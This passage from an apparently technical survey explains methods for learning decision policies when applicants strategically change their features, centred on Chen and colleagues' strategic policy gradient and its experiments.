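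Munro also ran the Bayesian search on simulated people who followed the fitted model, with 2,000 people in each of 500 periods. Average regret fell quickly towards zero. This search set only two probabilities, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones.

### When places are limited

In Munro's model the shop can give out as many coupons as it likes, so one customer's behaviour doesn't affect another's chances of getting one. But when a college has a fixed number of places and some applicants raise their test scores, the college has to raise its admission threshold, and others lose their places.

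In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager (2022) model a college that scores applicants by a weighted sum of their grades and test results and admits those with the highest scores. Applicants respond to the weights and to last year's threshold. If chance plays a large enough part in their results, the threshold settles at a single equilibrium for each set of weights. The gradient of the college's objective then has two parts. The model gradient is the effect of changing the weights while the threshold stays fixed, including the effect of applicants' response to the weights. The equilibrium gradient is the effect of the resulting change in the threshold.

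To estimate both parts, the college makes small random changes to the rule for each applicant. It might tell one applicant that maths will count slightly more than usual and another that it will count slightly less. The changes average out to zero, so the threshold hardly moves, and the college can estimate the gradient by regressing the outcomes on the changes. It can therefore learn about every weight from a single year's applicants. But each applicant has to understand and respond to a personal version of the rule. Munro avoids this requirement by using one policy per period.

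Sahoo and Wager tested this in a simulation based on records of 14,915 American students. The features were nine grades and test scores, and the college could admit 30% of applicants. The policies aimed to maximize the months that admitted students would spend in post-secondary education, averaged over all applicants. A policy that ignored the applicants' response achieved 4.02 months, one that accounted for the response but not for competition achieved 5.10, and one that accounted for both achieved 5.95. The best policy put a lot of weight on grades. The simulation assumed that richer students could raise their grades more easily, and these students also tended to stay in education longer, so their ability to raise their grades helped the college to pick them out.

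## Replacing the whole policy by what one person faces

When a bank publishes a policy for a month, thousands of people may respond, and Munro's search reduces all their responses to one average outcome. Chen and colleagues learn more from the same month by asking which part of the policy each applicant has reason to look at. A 50-year-old nurse who is thinking of selling some shares can't become a 30-year-old lawyer, so a young lawyer's chance of getting a loan doesn't matter to her. She only needs to know her own chance at each mix of cash and stocks.

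Chen and colleagues therefore split the features x into a manipulable part u, which takes one of a finite set of values, and a fixed part v. In their college example, v includes an applicant's school, major, early grades and demographics, while u could be a language test score that the applicant can still raise in the final year. The evaluation vector lists the policy's outputs for one person at every possible u:

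ζ(v, π) = (π(w, v) for every possible value w of the manipulable feature).

If u has five levels, ζ has five entries, regardless of how many features v contains or how many weights the policy network has. In the synthetic experiment of Chen and colleagues, the network has 1,351 parameters and ζ has five entries. In their loan experiment, the network has 25,741 parameters and ζ has ten entries.

### One person's choice

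Suppose the bank sorts applicants into five levels, from 0 to 4, by the share of their savings they hold in cash. The nurse is at level 1, and her evaluation vector is (0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.55, 0.6). A guaranteed loan is worth 1 to her, and each level she moves up or down reduces her payoff by 0.1.

| Level | Chance of a loan | Cost of moving | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
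| 2 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

She moves to level 2. Level 4 would give her the best chance of a loan, but each step beyond level 2 adds only 0.05 to her chance.

Now suppose the bank adds 0.3 to every entry. All five net benefits rise by 0.3, so she still moves to level 2, but the bank lends to her 80% of the time instead of 50%. The policy's value for her rises from 50 to 80 if lending to her at level 2 earns 100 on average, and falls from −50 to −80 if it loses 100. Chen and colleagues give a similar pair of vectors, and warn that how much a policy gets people to improve is only indirect evidence of its value.

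The bank can't set the incentive and the overall chance of a loan entirely separately, because every entry has to lie between 0 and 1. To make someone's approval probability 0.5 higher at the top level than at the bottom, it has to approve them at least half the time at the top. So to motivate an applicant whom it would rather refuse at every level, the bank has to risk making a loan it doesn't want to make.

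The example also assumes that the nurse applies in either case. If the forms are a nuisance, she might not apply under the original policy but might apply with the extra 0.3.

### From one person to the population

The bank wants to know the distribution of reported features, p(x; π). Since x consists of u and v, the definition of conditional probability gives

p(x; π) = p(u | v, π)·p(v | π).

Chen and colleagues simplify this with three assumptions:

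1. The policy changes only u. The fixed features of the people who apply have the same distribution under every policy, so p(v | π) = p(v).
2. People ignore the chances that the policy gives to anyone with different fixed features. The policy then affects a person only through ζ, so p(u | v, π) = p(u | v, ζ(v, π)).
3. Fixed features affect the choice of u only through ζ, so p(u | v, ζ) = p(u | ζ).

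Together these give

p(x; π) = p(u | ζ(v, π))·p(v).

In the corresponding causal graph, the policy and v determine the evaluation vector ζ. The reported level u depends on ζ and on the person's original level u₀, which the bank doesn't see. The outcome depends on u and v. No arrow goes directly from the policy to u, so the policy affects u only through ζ, which statisticians call a mediator.

The factorisation deals with the difficulty that Chen and Li acknowledged, that treating the policy as the cause requires the gradient of one function with respect to another. By the chain rule,

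∇_θ log p(x; π_θ) = ∇_ζ log p(u | ζ) · ∇_θ ζ(v, π_θ).

The bank can compute the last factor exactly, because it owns the policy network. It has to learn only how people respond to the few numbers in ζ. It doesn't need to model p(v), because p(v) doesn't depend on θ. Izzo and colleagues similarly reduced what had to be learned by using summary numbers for the whole population, whereas here each applicant has a separate summary.

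### The behaviour model

The bank can learn the remaining unknown, p(u | ζ), by ordinary classification. Each applicant supplies one training example, with ζ as the input and the reported level as the label. The behaviour model outputs a probability for each level, and training uses the cross-entropy loss. Chen and colleagues use a neural network or a Gaussian process classifier. The bank doesn't have to specify what people want or how hard it is for them to change.

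It doesn't need their starting levels, either. Suppose equal numbers of people start at each of the five levels, and all of them face the nurse's evaluation vector and her costs. Those who start at levels 0, 1 and 2 end up at level 2, and the others stay where they are. The correct output is (0, 0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2). These are probabilities because the bank can't see the starting levels, not because anyone chooses at random.

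The same model can also represent people who choose at random. In one simulation by Chen and colleagues, the probability of choosing a level is proportional to exp(5 × net benefit). Under that rule, the nurse would have a 35% chance of moving to level 2, a 27% chance of moving to level 3, a 21% chance of moving to level 4 and a 13% chance of staying at level 1. Adding a constant to ζ would not change these probabilities either.

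In the synthetic experiment, a classifier that took θ and v would need 1,371 inputs, and all 3,000 applicants in a round would share the same θ. With ζ as the input, those applicants can provide up to 3,000 different input vectors. This is the method's main advantage over learning D(θ), and it depends on assumption 3.

The model can still be wrong about incentives unlike any the bank has offered. If every past policy gave applicants only a slightly better chance at each higher level, the records contain little evidence about how they would react to a large jump. Bong similarly warns that an estimate of how far people can raise a score applies to the rule under which the bank collected the responses. It may not carry over to a different score, because the same effort can raise one score more than another.

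### When everyone faces the same incentive

Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2024) make a similar simplification, starting from labour economics, in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*. In their running example, an employer hires anyone whose test score is above a threshold θ. Before taking the test, workers decide whether to pay to acquire a skill.

Suppose the job is worth 1, and at some threshold 90% of skilled workers pass and 40% of unskilled workers do. As with the nurse, the response depends on the difference between the options, which here makes the skill worth 0.5, so everyone who can acquire it for less than 0.5 does so. At a stricter threshold, the pass rates might be 60% and 10%. The employer then hires fewer workers, but the same share of them acquire the skill because the difference is still 0.5.

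Bracale and colleagues treat the cost of the skill as random, to allow for differences between workers that the employer can't see. The share of workers who acquire the skill is then an increasing function of the incentive. The employer tries several thresholds, records the share each time, and fits an increasing curve. More generally, Bracale and colleagues prove that random costs can reproduce any response in which the share taking each action is an increasing function of that action's advantage over each alternative.

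The behaviour model of Chen and colleagues doesn't impose even this restriction, so a classifier fitted to limited data could predict that fewer people will choose a level when the bank makes it more attractive.

With two actions, Bracale and colleagues obtain regret of order M^(3/4) after M deployments, ignoring logarithms. This rate doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because θ affects the workers only through one number, the incentive. The general bound of Jagadeesan and colleagues grows as M^(11/12) when the effective dimension is ten. The better rate relies on knowing how test scores are distributed among skilled and unskilled workers, and on that distribution not changing with the threshold. Each threshold gives only one point on the curve, since all the workers face the same incentive. In the setting of Chen and colleagues, a single policy can create many incentives, because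 applicants with different fixed features can face different ones.

### When applicants affect each other

Assumption 2 rules out influence between people, so it fails in Sahoo and Wager's college example, where applicants compete for a fixed number of places. Each applicant's evaluation vector depends on how everyone else responds, so the college can't calculate it from the policy alone. The college could use the equilibrium threshold to calculate ζ, but it would also have to estimate how changing the policy moves that threshold.

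Influence can also work through imitation. If the nurse sells her shares because her colleagues did, her choice depends on their evaluation vectors as well as her own.

### When fixed features matter in other ways

Assumption 3 fails if the cost of changing u varies with v. Suppose another applicant at level 1 faces the same evaluation vector as the nurse, but her savings are in a fund with high exit fees, so each step costs her 0.4. Moving to level 2 would give her a net benefit of 0.1 and staying would give her 0.2, so she stays. If people in her profession tend to hold such funds, profession affects the reported level even among people with the same ζ.

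In Bong's simulation, members of the group that finds it easiest to raise their score can do so by up to 0.90, and members of the group that finds it hardest by up to 0.35. A threshold 0.5 above their current score would therefore lead the first group to raise their scores and have no effect on the second. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes how to estimate this difficulty by hiring people to game parts of a model and measuring how much more they do it when the reward is larger. It also shows that gaming can make predictions more accurate if people who find it easy tend to have different outcomes from the rest, because the gaming then helps predict the outcome.

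There is a less obvious problem even if everyone has the same costs. A person's choice depends on the original level u₀, and u₀ may depend on v. Averaging over the hidden starting levels gives

p(u | v, ζ) = Σ over u₀ of p(u | u₀, ζ)·p(u₀ | v).

The last factor contains v. Suppose all young applicants start at level 0 or 1, all older applicants start at level 3 or 4, and everyone faces the nurse's evaluation vector and costs. Every young applicant will report level 2, and every older applicant will stay at level 3 or 4. Age then perfectly predicts whether an applicant reports level 2 or a higher level, although no applicant considers age when deciding what to report.

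Chen and colleagues say that the standard best-response rule satisfies their assumptions, which is true if the starting level u₀ is held fixed. But the behaviour model doesn't take u₀ as an input, so assumption 3 also requires u₀ to be unrelated to v, except in special cases such as a policy that moves everybody to the same level.

The paper's experiments don't meet this condition. In the synthetic experiment, the probabilities of the starting levels are Softmax(Wv), where W is a fixed matrix and the softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities. In the loan experiment, v fully determines the starting level, which is a credit score that a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) computes from v.

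The appendix lists v as an input to the behaviour model alongside ζ, although the main text gives only ζ. Including v removes the need for assumption 3. The factorisation becomes

p(x; π) = p(u | v, ζ(v, π))·p(v),

and the chain rule still works, since v doesn't change with θ. The cost is a larger model, with 25 inputs instead of five in the synthetic experiment and 65 instead of ten in the loan experiment. This is still far fewer than the number of policy parameters. Leaving v out would make the model wrong, but perhaps still better than ignoring the response altogether, as Lin and Zrnic found with their misspecified models.

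### Why the bank has to vary its policy

Once v is added as an input, a bank with records from a single deployment can't tell whether v or ζ is responsible for what people report, because v determines ζ under any one policy.

Suppose there are two types of applicant, A and B, and two levels of cash. Policy 1 gives type A a 0.4 better chance of a loan at the upper level and gives type B a 0.1 better chance. The bank finds that 80% of type A and 30% of type B report the upper level. Perhaps type A responded to the larger incentive, or perhaps most of them held that much cash already. Policy 2, which swaps the incentives, separates the two explanations:

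| | Type A, policy 1 | Type B, policy 1 | Type A, policy 2 | Type B, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra chance at the upper level | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Share at the upper level if only ζ matters | 80% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Share at the upper level if only v matters | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |

*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* examines the same difficulty for predictions that affect outcomes. Chen and colleagues suggest using the variation in θ that training already produces through random starting weights and random samples of applicants, instead of adding noise to the policy. They argue that this variation is unrelated to the characteristics of new applicants, because θ depends only on the starting weights and on earlier applicants.

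That argument requires successive groups of applicants to be independent. In a recession, defaults among earlier borrowers might lead the bank to tighten its policy just as new applicants run down their cash. The behaviour model could then attribute the fall in cash to the policy rather than to the recession.

The policies also have to differ enough from one another. If training moves the policy slowly in one direction, applicants of a given type will face nearly the same ζ every month. Even if the policy changes a lot, 30 deployments can give people with identical fixed features at most 30 different evaluation vectors. So once v itself matters, some of the data shortage that affects D(θ) returns. The classifier can reduce this shortage by generalizing across people with similar fixed features, under the assumption that they respond in similar ways.

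### Whether the treatment effect stays the same

The factorisation predicts only which features people will report. To calculate the policy's value, the bank also needs the treatment effect for people who report those features:

V(π) = E over v of Σ over u of p(u | ζ(v, π))·π(u, v)·τ(u, v).

Chen and colleagues assume that τ(u, v) doesn't depend on the policy, although it does when people change only how they look, as in the models of Munro and Bong. In that case even a perfect behaviour model wouldn't protect the bank from losses, because it predicts what people will report, not whether they will repay.

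Chen and colleagues add that faking would cast doubt on the split between u and v, because people might fake features that the bank treats as fixed. Their method is therefore better suited to features that the bank can check.

### Why a short list of options

A person can hold any share of savings in cash, so the finite set of levels needs a justification. Chen and colleagues justify it by arguing that people can't optimise against a complicated function, an idea economists call bounded rationality. Chen and Li write that people are capable only of "selecting the maximum among finite numbers".

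Restricting u to a finite set also simplifies the behaviour model, because its input is then a short vector and its task is classification. If u were continuous, the input would be a whole curve, π(·, v), and the output would be a probability density.

The psychological argument is plausible, but it supports using a short list of options, which may not be the bank's list. If a consultant advises the nurse to compare 35%, 45% and 55% cash, she will respond to the policy's outputs at those three points. The bank's evaluation vector might contain none of them.

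The list also grows quickly when people can change several features. Two test scores with five levels each have 25 combinations, and three have 125. Chen and colleagues recommend between five and 20 levels in total, so in practice the method suits problems where people can change only one or two features.

### Policies with steps

A bank can bring people's options closer to its own list by using a piecewise-constant policy, which gives the same chance to everyone within an interval of u. Suppose the chance of a loan is 0.2 for applicants with less than 50% in cash, 0.6 from 50% up to 80%, and 0.7 from 80%. An applicant has 30% in cash. Moving all her savings would cost her 1, and smaller moves cost proportionally less. Her net benefit, the chance of a loan minus the cost of moving, is 0.2 if she stays, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 if she moves to 50%, and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 if she moves to 80%. She moves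 to exactly 50%, because going to 55% would cost more and wouldn't improve her chance.

Chen and colleagues prove that under such a policy, everyone who moves goes to a step or as close to one as possible. The proof assumes only that people choose the option they value most and that, if two options give the same chance of treatment, they prefer the nearer one. If the policy rewards lower values of u, people who move down stop just below a step.

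People who don't move remain spread across the intervals, while newcomers to an interval gather at its lower end, and this can make the treatment effect depend on the policy again. Suppose lending to someone earns 100 times their share in cash. If the original members of the interval from 50% to 80% are evenly spread, lending to them earns 65 on average. Newcomers all arrive at 50%, so lending to them earns 50. If they make up half of the interval, its average falls to 57.5, even though they have made a real change and the revenue at each exact share is the same as before. With intervals a third as wide, the gap between newcomers and original members would be 5 instead of 15.

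Narrower intervals require more data because the behaviour model has more levels to predict. Wider intervals make the policy less precise, since it can't distinguish an applicant with 52% in cash from one with 79%. Chen and colleagues describe the loss of precision as tiny, but say they can't work out in general how much the discretisation affects the estimated gradient.

Chen and colleagues simulated people who chose among 15 or 50 levels while the learner grouped those levels into between two and ten. With ten groups and 15 true levels, the policy did almost as well as in the original experiment, where people and learner used the same five levels and the best value was about 5.3. With 50 true levels, the value fell by about 0.5. The results depended mainly on how many groups the learner used. Ten groups needed more data, so they collected it for 90 rounds instead of 30 before using the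 behaviour model.

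## Training a policy through the predicted response

If a bank can predict which level each applicant will report under a new policy, it can account for that response during training. Chen and colleagues do this with a method they call the strategic policy gradient. It has the same two terms as the gradient of the performative risk, and the term for changes in the data comes from the behaviour model.

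### The algorithm

The bank starts with a warm-up period, in which it trains as though nobody responded. In each round it deploys its policy network and records each applicant's reported features xᵢ and evaluation vector, whether it lent to them, and the revenue. It uses these records to update τ̂, its estimate of the treatment effect. It then moves the parameters θ a small step in the direction

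(1/n) Σ ∇_θ π_θ(xᵢ)·τ̂(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the n applicants in the round. This ordinary gradient raises the chance of a loan wherever lending looks profitable and lowers it elsewhere. Chen and Li describe the warm-up as a way to keep performance stable while the bank collects data.

At the end of the warm-up, the bank trains the behaviour model q(u | ζ) on all the records so far. From then on it uses the full gradient,

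(1/n) Σ [∇_θ π_θ(xᵢ)·τ̂(xᵢ) + π_θ(xᵢ)·τ̂(xᵢ)·∇_θ log q(uᵢ | ζ(vᵢ, π_θ))].

The second part is the data term. When lending to an applicant is profitable, this term pushes θ in a direction that would lead more people to report that applicant's level. By the chain rule, ∇_θ log q is the product of ∇_ζ log q and ∇_θ ζ. The bank has to estimate ∇_ζ log q, but it can calculate ∇_θ ζ exactly by backpropagation through its own network, as it already does in training. With five levels and 1,351 weights, the bank estimates five numbers for each applicant and calculates 6,755 (5 × 1,351).

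The data term can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a group of applicants all start at the lower of two levels, and moving up costs each of them 0.1. Lending earns the bank 20 on average at the lower level and 100 at the upper. The chance of a loan is 0.5 at the lower level and 0.6 at the upper, so the net benefit is 0.5 either way. If people choose at random, as in the softmax simulation of Chen and colleagues, half of them move up. The bank's expected revenue then changes at these rates per unit of probability:

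| Change | Ordinary term | Data term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the chance at the lower level | 10 | −62.5 | −52.5 |
| Raise the chance at the upper level | 50 | 62.5 | 112.5 |

The ordinary gradient raises the chance of a loan at both levels. If training continues until everyone gets a loan, the bank earns about 50 per applicant. The full gradient lowers the chance at the lower level, even though loans there are profitable, because a lower chance gives people a reason to move up. If the bank lends to everybody at the upper level and nobody at the lower, 99% of applicants move up and the bank earns about 99 per applicant.

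Once both models are fitted, the bank could in principle continue training without deploying anything, by predicting what past applicants would report under each new policy. This would resemble the plug-in method of Lin and Zrnic. Chen and colleagues instead deploy every new policy. The formula therefore uses applicants who have responded to the current policy, and errors in the behaviour model affect only the data term. But the algorithm as they list it fits the behaviour model only once. If later policies create incentives unlike any in the warm-up, the bank will collect the records it needs to correct the model, but the algorithm will not use them.

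Chen and colleagues also advise against momentum, a common training technique that adds past gradients to the current one. Past gradients reflect how people responded to earlier policies, so they can push the training in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues instead recommend Adagrad, an optimiser that uses past gradients only to adjust the size of each step.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem limits how far the policy can stay from a point where the gradient of the value V is zero. Let l bound how fast that gradient can change with θ. With a step size of 1/l, the result of Chen and colleagues simplifies to

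min over t ≤ T of ‖∇V(π_θₜ)‖² ≤ 4lB/T + G² + κ²·log(1/δ)/n,

where T is the number of rounds after the warm-up, B is the largest possible treatment effect, G bounds the systematic error in the estimated gradient, κ is a constant, and δ sets the probability that the bound fails. The minimum means that at least one of the T policies has a small gradient, which need not be the last one. More rounds reduce the first term and more people per round reduce the last, but G shrinks only if the bank's two fitted models improve. The part of G that comes from the behaviour model falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many people.

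The algorithm uses the behaviour model's slopes, which can be wrong even when the model predicts probabilities well. For example, adding a ripple of 0.01·sin(1000ζ) changes each probability by at most 0.01 but can change a slope by up to 10. Chen and colleagues exclude this with the theorem's first main condition, which is that the true response and the fitted model belong to the same reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). An RKHS is a set of functions built from a kernel, here a smooth one, with a measure of distance under which functions that are close also have similar slopes.

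The theorem also requires every level to have probability at least ι, for some ι > 0, under every evaluation vector, because the algorithm uses log q, which goes to −∞ as q approaches zero. V must also be smooth and concave in θ. The remaining conditions are more routine and include limits on the size of the treatment effect and on the slope of the policy.

Deterministic best responses violate the first two conditions. When everyone faces the nurse's evaluation vector and costs, nobody reports level 0 or 1, so those levels have probability zero. As ζ changes, the share of people reporting each level stays constant until a whole group switches level, and then it jumps. A smooth kernel can't represent these jumps. The true slope is zero between them and undefined at them. A fitted classifier replaces each jump with a gradual change, which gives the algorithm a usable slope, but the theorem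 doesn't cover this case.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the lower bound ι would hold if a few people at every level never responded, or if the institution hid its policy from a small random group. The bound also holds if people choose by the softmax rule, but ι can then be tiny. With five levels and a cost of 0.1 per level, the probability that someone at the bottom chooses the top can be as low as 0.0004. The formula for G contains 1/ι², which would then be about six million, so the theorem would guarantee very little at realistic sample sizes.

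Neural networks violate an assumption in each of their roles. A behaviour model that is a finite network generally doesn't belong to an RKHS, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and a policy network's weight symmetries generally make V non-concave. Without concavity, the proof still shows that the gradient becomes small, because that step needs only smoothness. But a small gradient no longer guarantees a nearly optimal policy, so training could stop at a local optimum. Chen and Li say that guarantees for this kind of problem are usually local.

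Two steps in the proof need stronger conditions than those stated. The bound on slopes uses the RKHS distance between the fitted and true response, but the proof then substitutes the average difference in their probabilities, which can be small even when the slopes are badly wrong, as in the ripple example. The condition on the treatment effect limits only the average of τ̂ − τ. An estimate that is 10 too high for half the applicants and 10 too low for the rest has an average error of zero, so it would satisfy the condition and still lead the bank to lend to the wrong people. The theorem is therefore more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a guarantee, and the case for the method depends mainly on its experiments.

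### The synthetic test

The main experiment, from 2024, is a simulation with 3,000 people per round. Each person has 20 fixed features and one of five levels of the manipulable feature. The policy network has 1,351 parameters. The treatment effect is the sum of a part that depends on the fixed features and a part that is −5, −2.5, 0, 2.5 or 5, depending on the level. Each person gains 1 from treatment and loses 0.1 for each level they move. The first 30 rounds are a warm-up, and the next 70 use the full gradient. Chen and colleagues ran everything with ten random seeds.

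The experiments compare the method with three others. The first, the cutoff rule, uses the true treatment effects, which the other methods have to estimate. The second continues with the ordinary gradient. The third, called end-to-end, uses the full gradient, but its behaviour model takes θ and v as input instead of ζ and v.

| Method | Final policy value | People who changed level | Average change in level |
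|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic policy gradient | 5.23 | 74% | 1.87 |
| Cutoff rule | 2.92 | 38% | 0.74 |
| Ordinary gradient | 2.89 | 31% | 0.59 |
| θ as the input | 2.76 | 24% | 0.48 |

The standard errors are at most 0.06, so the lead of the strategic policy gradient is far too large to be due to chance. Its final value was almost the same at costs of 0.05 and 0.15 per level (5.19 and 5.21).

An example shows where the gain comes from. If a person's fixed features contribute 3 to the treatment effect, the effects at the five levels are −2, 0.5, 3, 5.5 and 8. The cutoff rule treats this person at every level except the lowest. If they start at the lowest level, they move up one, and treatment gains only 0.5. If they start higher, they stay at their level. A policy that treats them only at the top level gains 8, because they will always move there. Even from the lowest level, the move lowers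 their payoff by only 0.4, which is less than the treatment is worth to them.

The best possible policy in this simulation treats people only at the top level, whenever the effect there is positive. Its value depends on the random weights on the fixed features, but is about 5.3 for weights of typical size. The method therefore came close to the best possible result.

### Why the θ-input model failed

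The warm-up produces 90,000 records but only 30 values of θ, and the θ-input model has to learn from those 30 values how people respond to changes in 1,351 numbers. The same records contain up to 90,000 different values of ζ, each with only five entries.

This variation also includes the incentives that matter later. Under the cutoff rule, roughly one person in six has fixed features that make treatment worthwhile only at the top level. Their evaluation vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and almost everyone who faces it moves to the top level. The behaviour model can learn this response during the warm-up and apply it to people who have so far also been treated at lower levels. This assumes that those people respond to the same incentives in the same way, which is true in the simulation because everyone has the same costs.

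Chen and colleagues found that the θ-input model's predictions hardly changed with θ, so the data term was almost zero. The policy trained with this model kept the value it had reached in the warm-up. The ordinary gradient ended slightly higher, which they attribute to momentum carried over from the warm-up. The gap between 2.76 and 2.89 is therefore probably not informative.

The θ-input model was a plain network that did not account for weight symmetries. A model that treats networks as identical when they differ only in the order of their hidden units might do better in some settings, but probably not here. All 30 values of θ in a run came from one training path, along which the hidden units were unlikely to change places. The model more likely failed because there were too few distinct values of θ.

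The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of two changes that Chen and colleagues made together. They described the policy by its outputs instead of its weights, and they gave the model only the outputs that concern a particular person. The policy's outputs for a fixed list of 100 imaginary applicants would also describe the function instead of its parameters, but the 30 policies would still provide only 30 distinct inputs. The results are therefore strong evidence that person-specific evaluation vectors help, but weaker evidence that a learner should always represent the policy as a function.

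### Noise and coarser levels

In two further versions of the synthetic test, people responded less predictably. In one, each person misjudged the chances of treatment by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, equal to the cost of moving one level. In the other, people chose by the softmax rule. The method still did well in both and beat the cutoff rule. Chen and colleagues did not report results for the θ-input model in these versions.

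They also replaced the neural-network behaviour model with a Gaussian process classifier, which fits the RKHS assumptions better, and got almost the same policy values. Gaussian processes become impractical with many inputs, so they used neural networks everywhere else.

In the tests with coarser levels, a finer policy needed more data. With ten groups, the longer warm-up took 90 rounds of 3,000 people, or 270,000 in total, but training still converged about 30 rounds later. Most of the extra data therefore went into learning how people respond rather than improving the policy.

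### The loan test

The second experiment used 307,508 real loan records with 55 fixed features. The policy network had 25,741 parameters. Chen and colleagues spread the records over 300 rounds, or about 1,000 applicants each, and used the first 100 as the warm-up. (Chen and Li show a warm-up of 50 rounds in their slides.)

The records show only how borrowers behaved under the lender's actual rules, so Chen and colleagues had to simulate the response to a new policy. They trained two random forests to predict repayment and turned the weaker one's output into a credit score with ten levels, which applicants could raise at a cost. They set the true chance of repayment to 0.4 times the stronger forest's prediction plus 0.6 times the score. A default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan of the same size earned.

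These choices make a higher score very valuable to the bank. For example, the stronger forest might predict that an applicant has a 90% chance of repaying. If the applicant's score is 0.7, the true chance is 78%, and the bank expects to lose 10% of the loan amount. If the score is 0.9, the true chance is 90%, and the bank expects to earn 50%. The Setup assumes that paying to raise the score actually makes an applicant more likely to repay.

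| Cost per level | Strategic policy gradient | Ordinary gradient | Cutoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.51 | 2.35 | 1.74 |
| 0.15 | 3.48 | 2.28 | 1.74 |
| 0.20 | 3.08 | 2.26 | 1.71 |

The values are final revenues in units of 100,000. Chen and colleagues did not run the θ-input model on the loan data, because it scales poorly to so many parameters and had already failed in the synthetic test. The two inputs are therefore compared directly on only one simulated population.

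At a cost of 0.1, the method led every applicant to raise their score to the top level. At 0.2, it moved applicants by 1.26 levels on average, almost the same as the 1.25 for the ordinary gradient, but it earned much more. The difference must come from who moved and who got loans, not from how much people moved overall. The results also varied more from round to round at this cost. Chen and colleagues suggest that the behaviour model is harder to learn when fewer people respond. At 0.3, the method did no better than the ordinary gradient.

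Chen and colleagues take the ordinary gradient's surprising lead over the cutoff rule as a sign that the cutoff rule may not be performatively stable in complex settings. But they hold τ(x) fixed, so lending wherever it is positive is the best policy for any population, including the one that the cutoff rule itself brings about, and the rule must therefore be stable. A likelier explanation is that the network had not reached the cutoff rule, and that its errors happened to give applicants more reason to improve. At a cost of 0.1, the ordinary gradient's revenue peaked at 2.61 and then fell to 2.35, which is consistent with slowly approaching the cutoff rule's 1.74. If so, the ordinary gradient's score depends partly on when training stopped.

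Errors in estimating the treatment effect also reduced revenue. The cutoff rule in the table earned 1.74 using the true effects, but only about 1.29 when Chen and colleagues used effects estimated from a policy that lent to 90% of applicants regardless of their features.

### How far the experiments support the method

In every test, people chose from a finite list of levels by comparing their chance of treatment at each level with the cost of getting there. Everyone had the same costs, nobody copied anyone else, and the treatment effect never depended on the policy. These conditions are close to the method's assumptions, except that the fixed features help determine where people start. The behaviour model did, however, receive those features as an extra input.

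As of February 2026, Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had recorded a distribution map from real deployments. They point out that real experiments are slow because people may take years to change their finances before applying again. If a bank changed its policy once a month, the synthetic test would take more than eight years and the loan test would take 25.

The tests with low costs may also be too easy. In the synthetic test, a bank with good estimates of the treatment effect could try five simple rules: treat people with positive effects at any level, at level 1 or above, at level 2 or above, and so on. The strictest rule is the best possible policy, and the bank would find it in five deployments without a behaviour model. The same is true of the loan test at a cost of 0.1, where reaching the top level would cost applicants at most 0.9. At a cost of 0.2, some people are too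 far from the top to make the move worthwhile, so a personalised policy can help more. But people start only about 2.2 levels below the top on average, which would cost 0.44, so many could still reach it. It's unclear how close 3.08 is to the best possible revenue.

Chen and colleagues left out derivative-free optimisation because it reduces each round to a single number. The comparison would have been lopsided with 1,351 parameters. A fairer test would allow a different policy class for each method. Munro's search, for example, might do well with a policy with only a few parameters.

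### Later work

There seems to be no independent replication of these experiments, but several papers from 2026 take up parts of the problem.

*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) compares two ways of training a policy that sets approval probabilities in a simulated population. Both use the same policy network and optimiser. One treats the population's changes as fixed, and the other uses Performative Policy Gradient, a 2025 method that differentiates through a simplified model of the population. This model tracks group averages over a whole episode, so the gradient includes each decision's effects on later applicants. As with the strategic policy gradient, the predicted response is used only to compute the gradient. The reported results come from a separate, fuller simulation, so an error in the simplified model can misdirect training but can't inflate those results.

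Bong tested the case that Chen and colleagues exclude, in which people change only how they look. In a simulation from November 2026, the learner used data from 6,000 people to estimate the treatment effect and from another 1,200 to estimate how far people could raise their scores. A threshold with no correction for gaming lost 0.128 compared with the ideal policy, while one corrected with these estimates lost 0.012.

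The response was easy to estimate because it was deterministic. If someone 0.4 below the threshold gets over it and someone 0.6 below doesn't, people in that group can raise their scores by at least 0.4 and less than 0.6. With enough people, the estimate was off by only about 0.003. But when responses were noisy, some people 0.4 below the threshold failed to cross it while others 0.6 below succeeded, and no single limit fitted the data. A behaviour model that predicts probabilities can handle such noise, but the bank still couldn't use it to tell which people at a given level had faked their way there.

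For that, the bank needs to know applicants' features before they respond to the policy. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) obtains this information by changing the order of events. An applicant applies before learning anything about the policy. If the bank refuses, it recommends a few changes and states the chance of approval after each one. The applicant can then make one of these changes and reapply, or do nothing. The bank therefore sees the applicant's features both before and after the response.

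Each choice limits the range of possible values for the applicant's cost of changing. Suppose her chance of a loan is 0.2 now, 0.5 after a change of size 1, and 0.6 after a change of size 3. If her cost is α per unit of change and she picks the smaller change, then 0.5 − α must be greater than both 0.2 and 0.6 − 3α, so α lies between 0.05 and 0.3. The bank can combine many such ranges to estimate how α varies with people's original features. It can then use the records of one deployment to predict how the same population would respond to a different policy and to estimate that policy's value.

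This avoids the long warm-up, but it requires assumptions that Chen and colleagues don't make. The bank must know how to measure the size of a change, α must follow a log-normal distribution, and people must consider only the changes that the bank recommends. In addition, Vo and colleagues estimate the value of a given policy but don't train a new one. Their approach also requires the rule to stay secret until people first apply. If consultants or earlier applicants reveal it, people will adjust their features before applying, and the bank won't see their original features.

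## When people see only a score, a decision or an announcement

The strategic policy gradient assumes that each applicant knows her chance of a loan at every level she could report. Many people know much less. Someone who hasn't applied yet may have seen only the bank's advertisement, and a borrower may know her interest rate but not the risk score behind it. For these people, even the policy function is more than they respond to. The possible causes of a change in the data, from most to least detailed, include:

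| What people respond to | Example |
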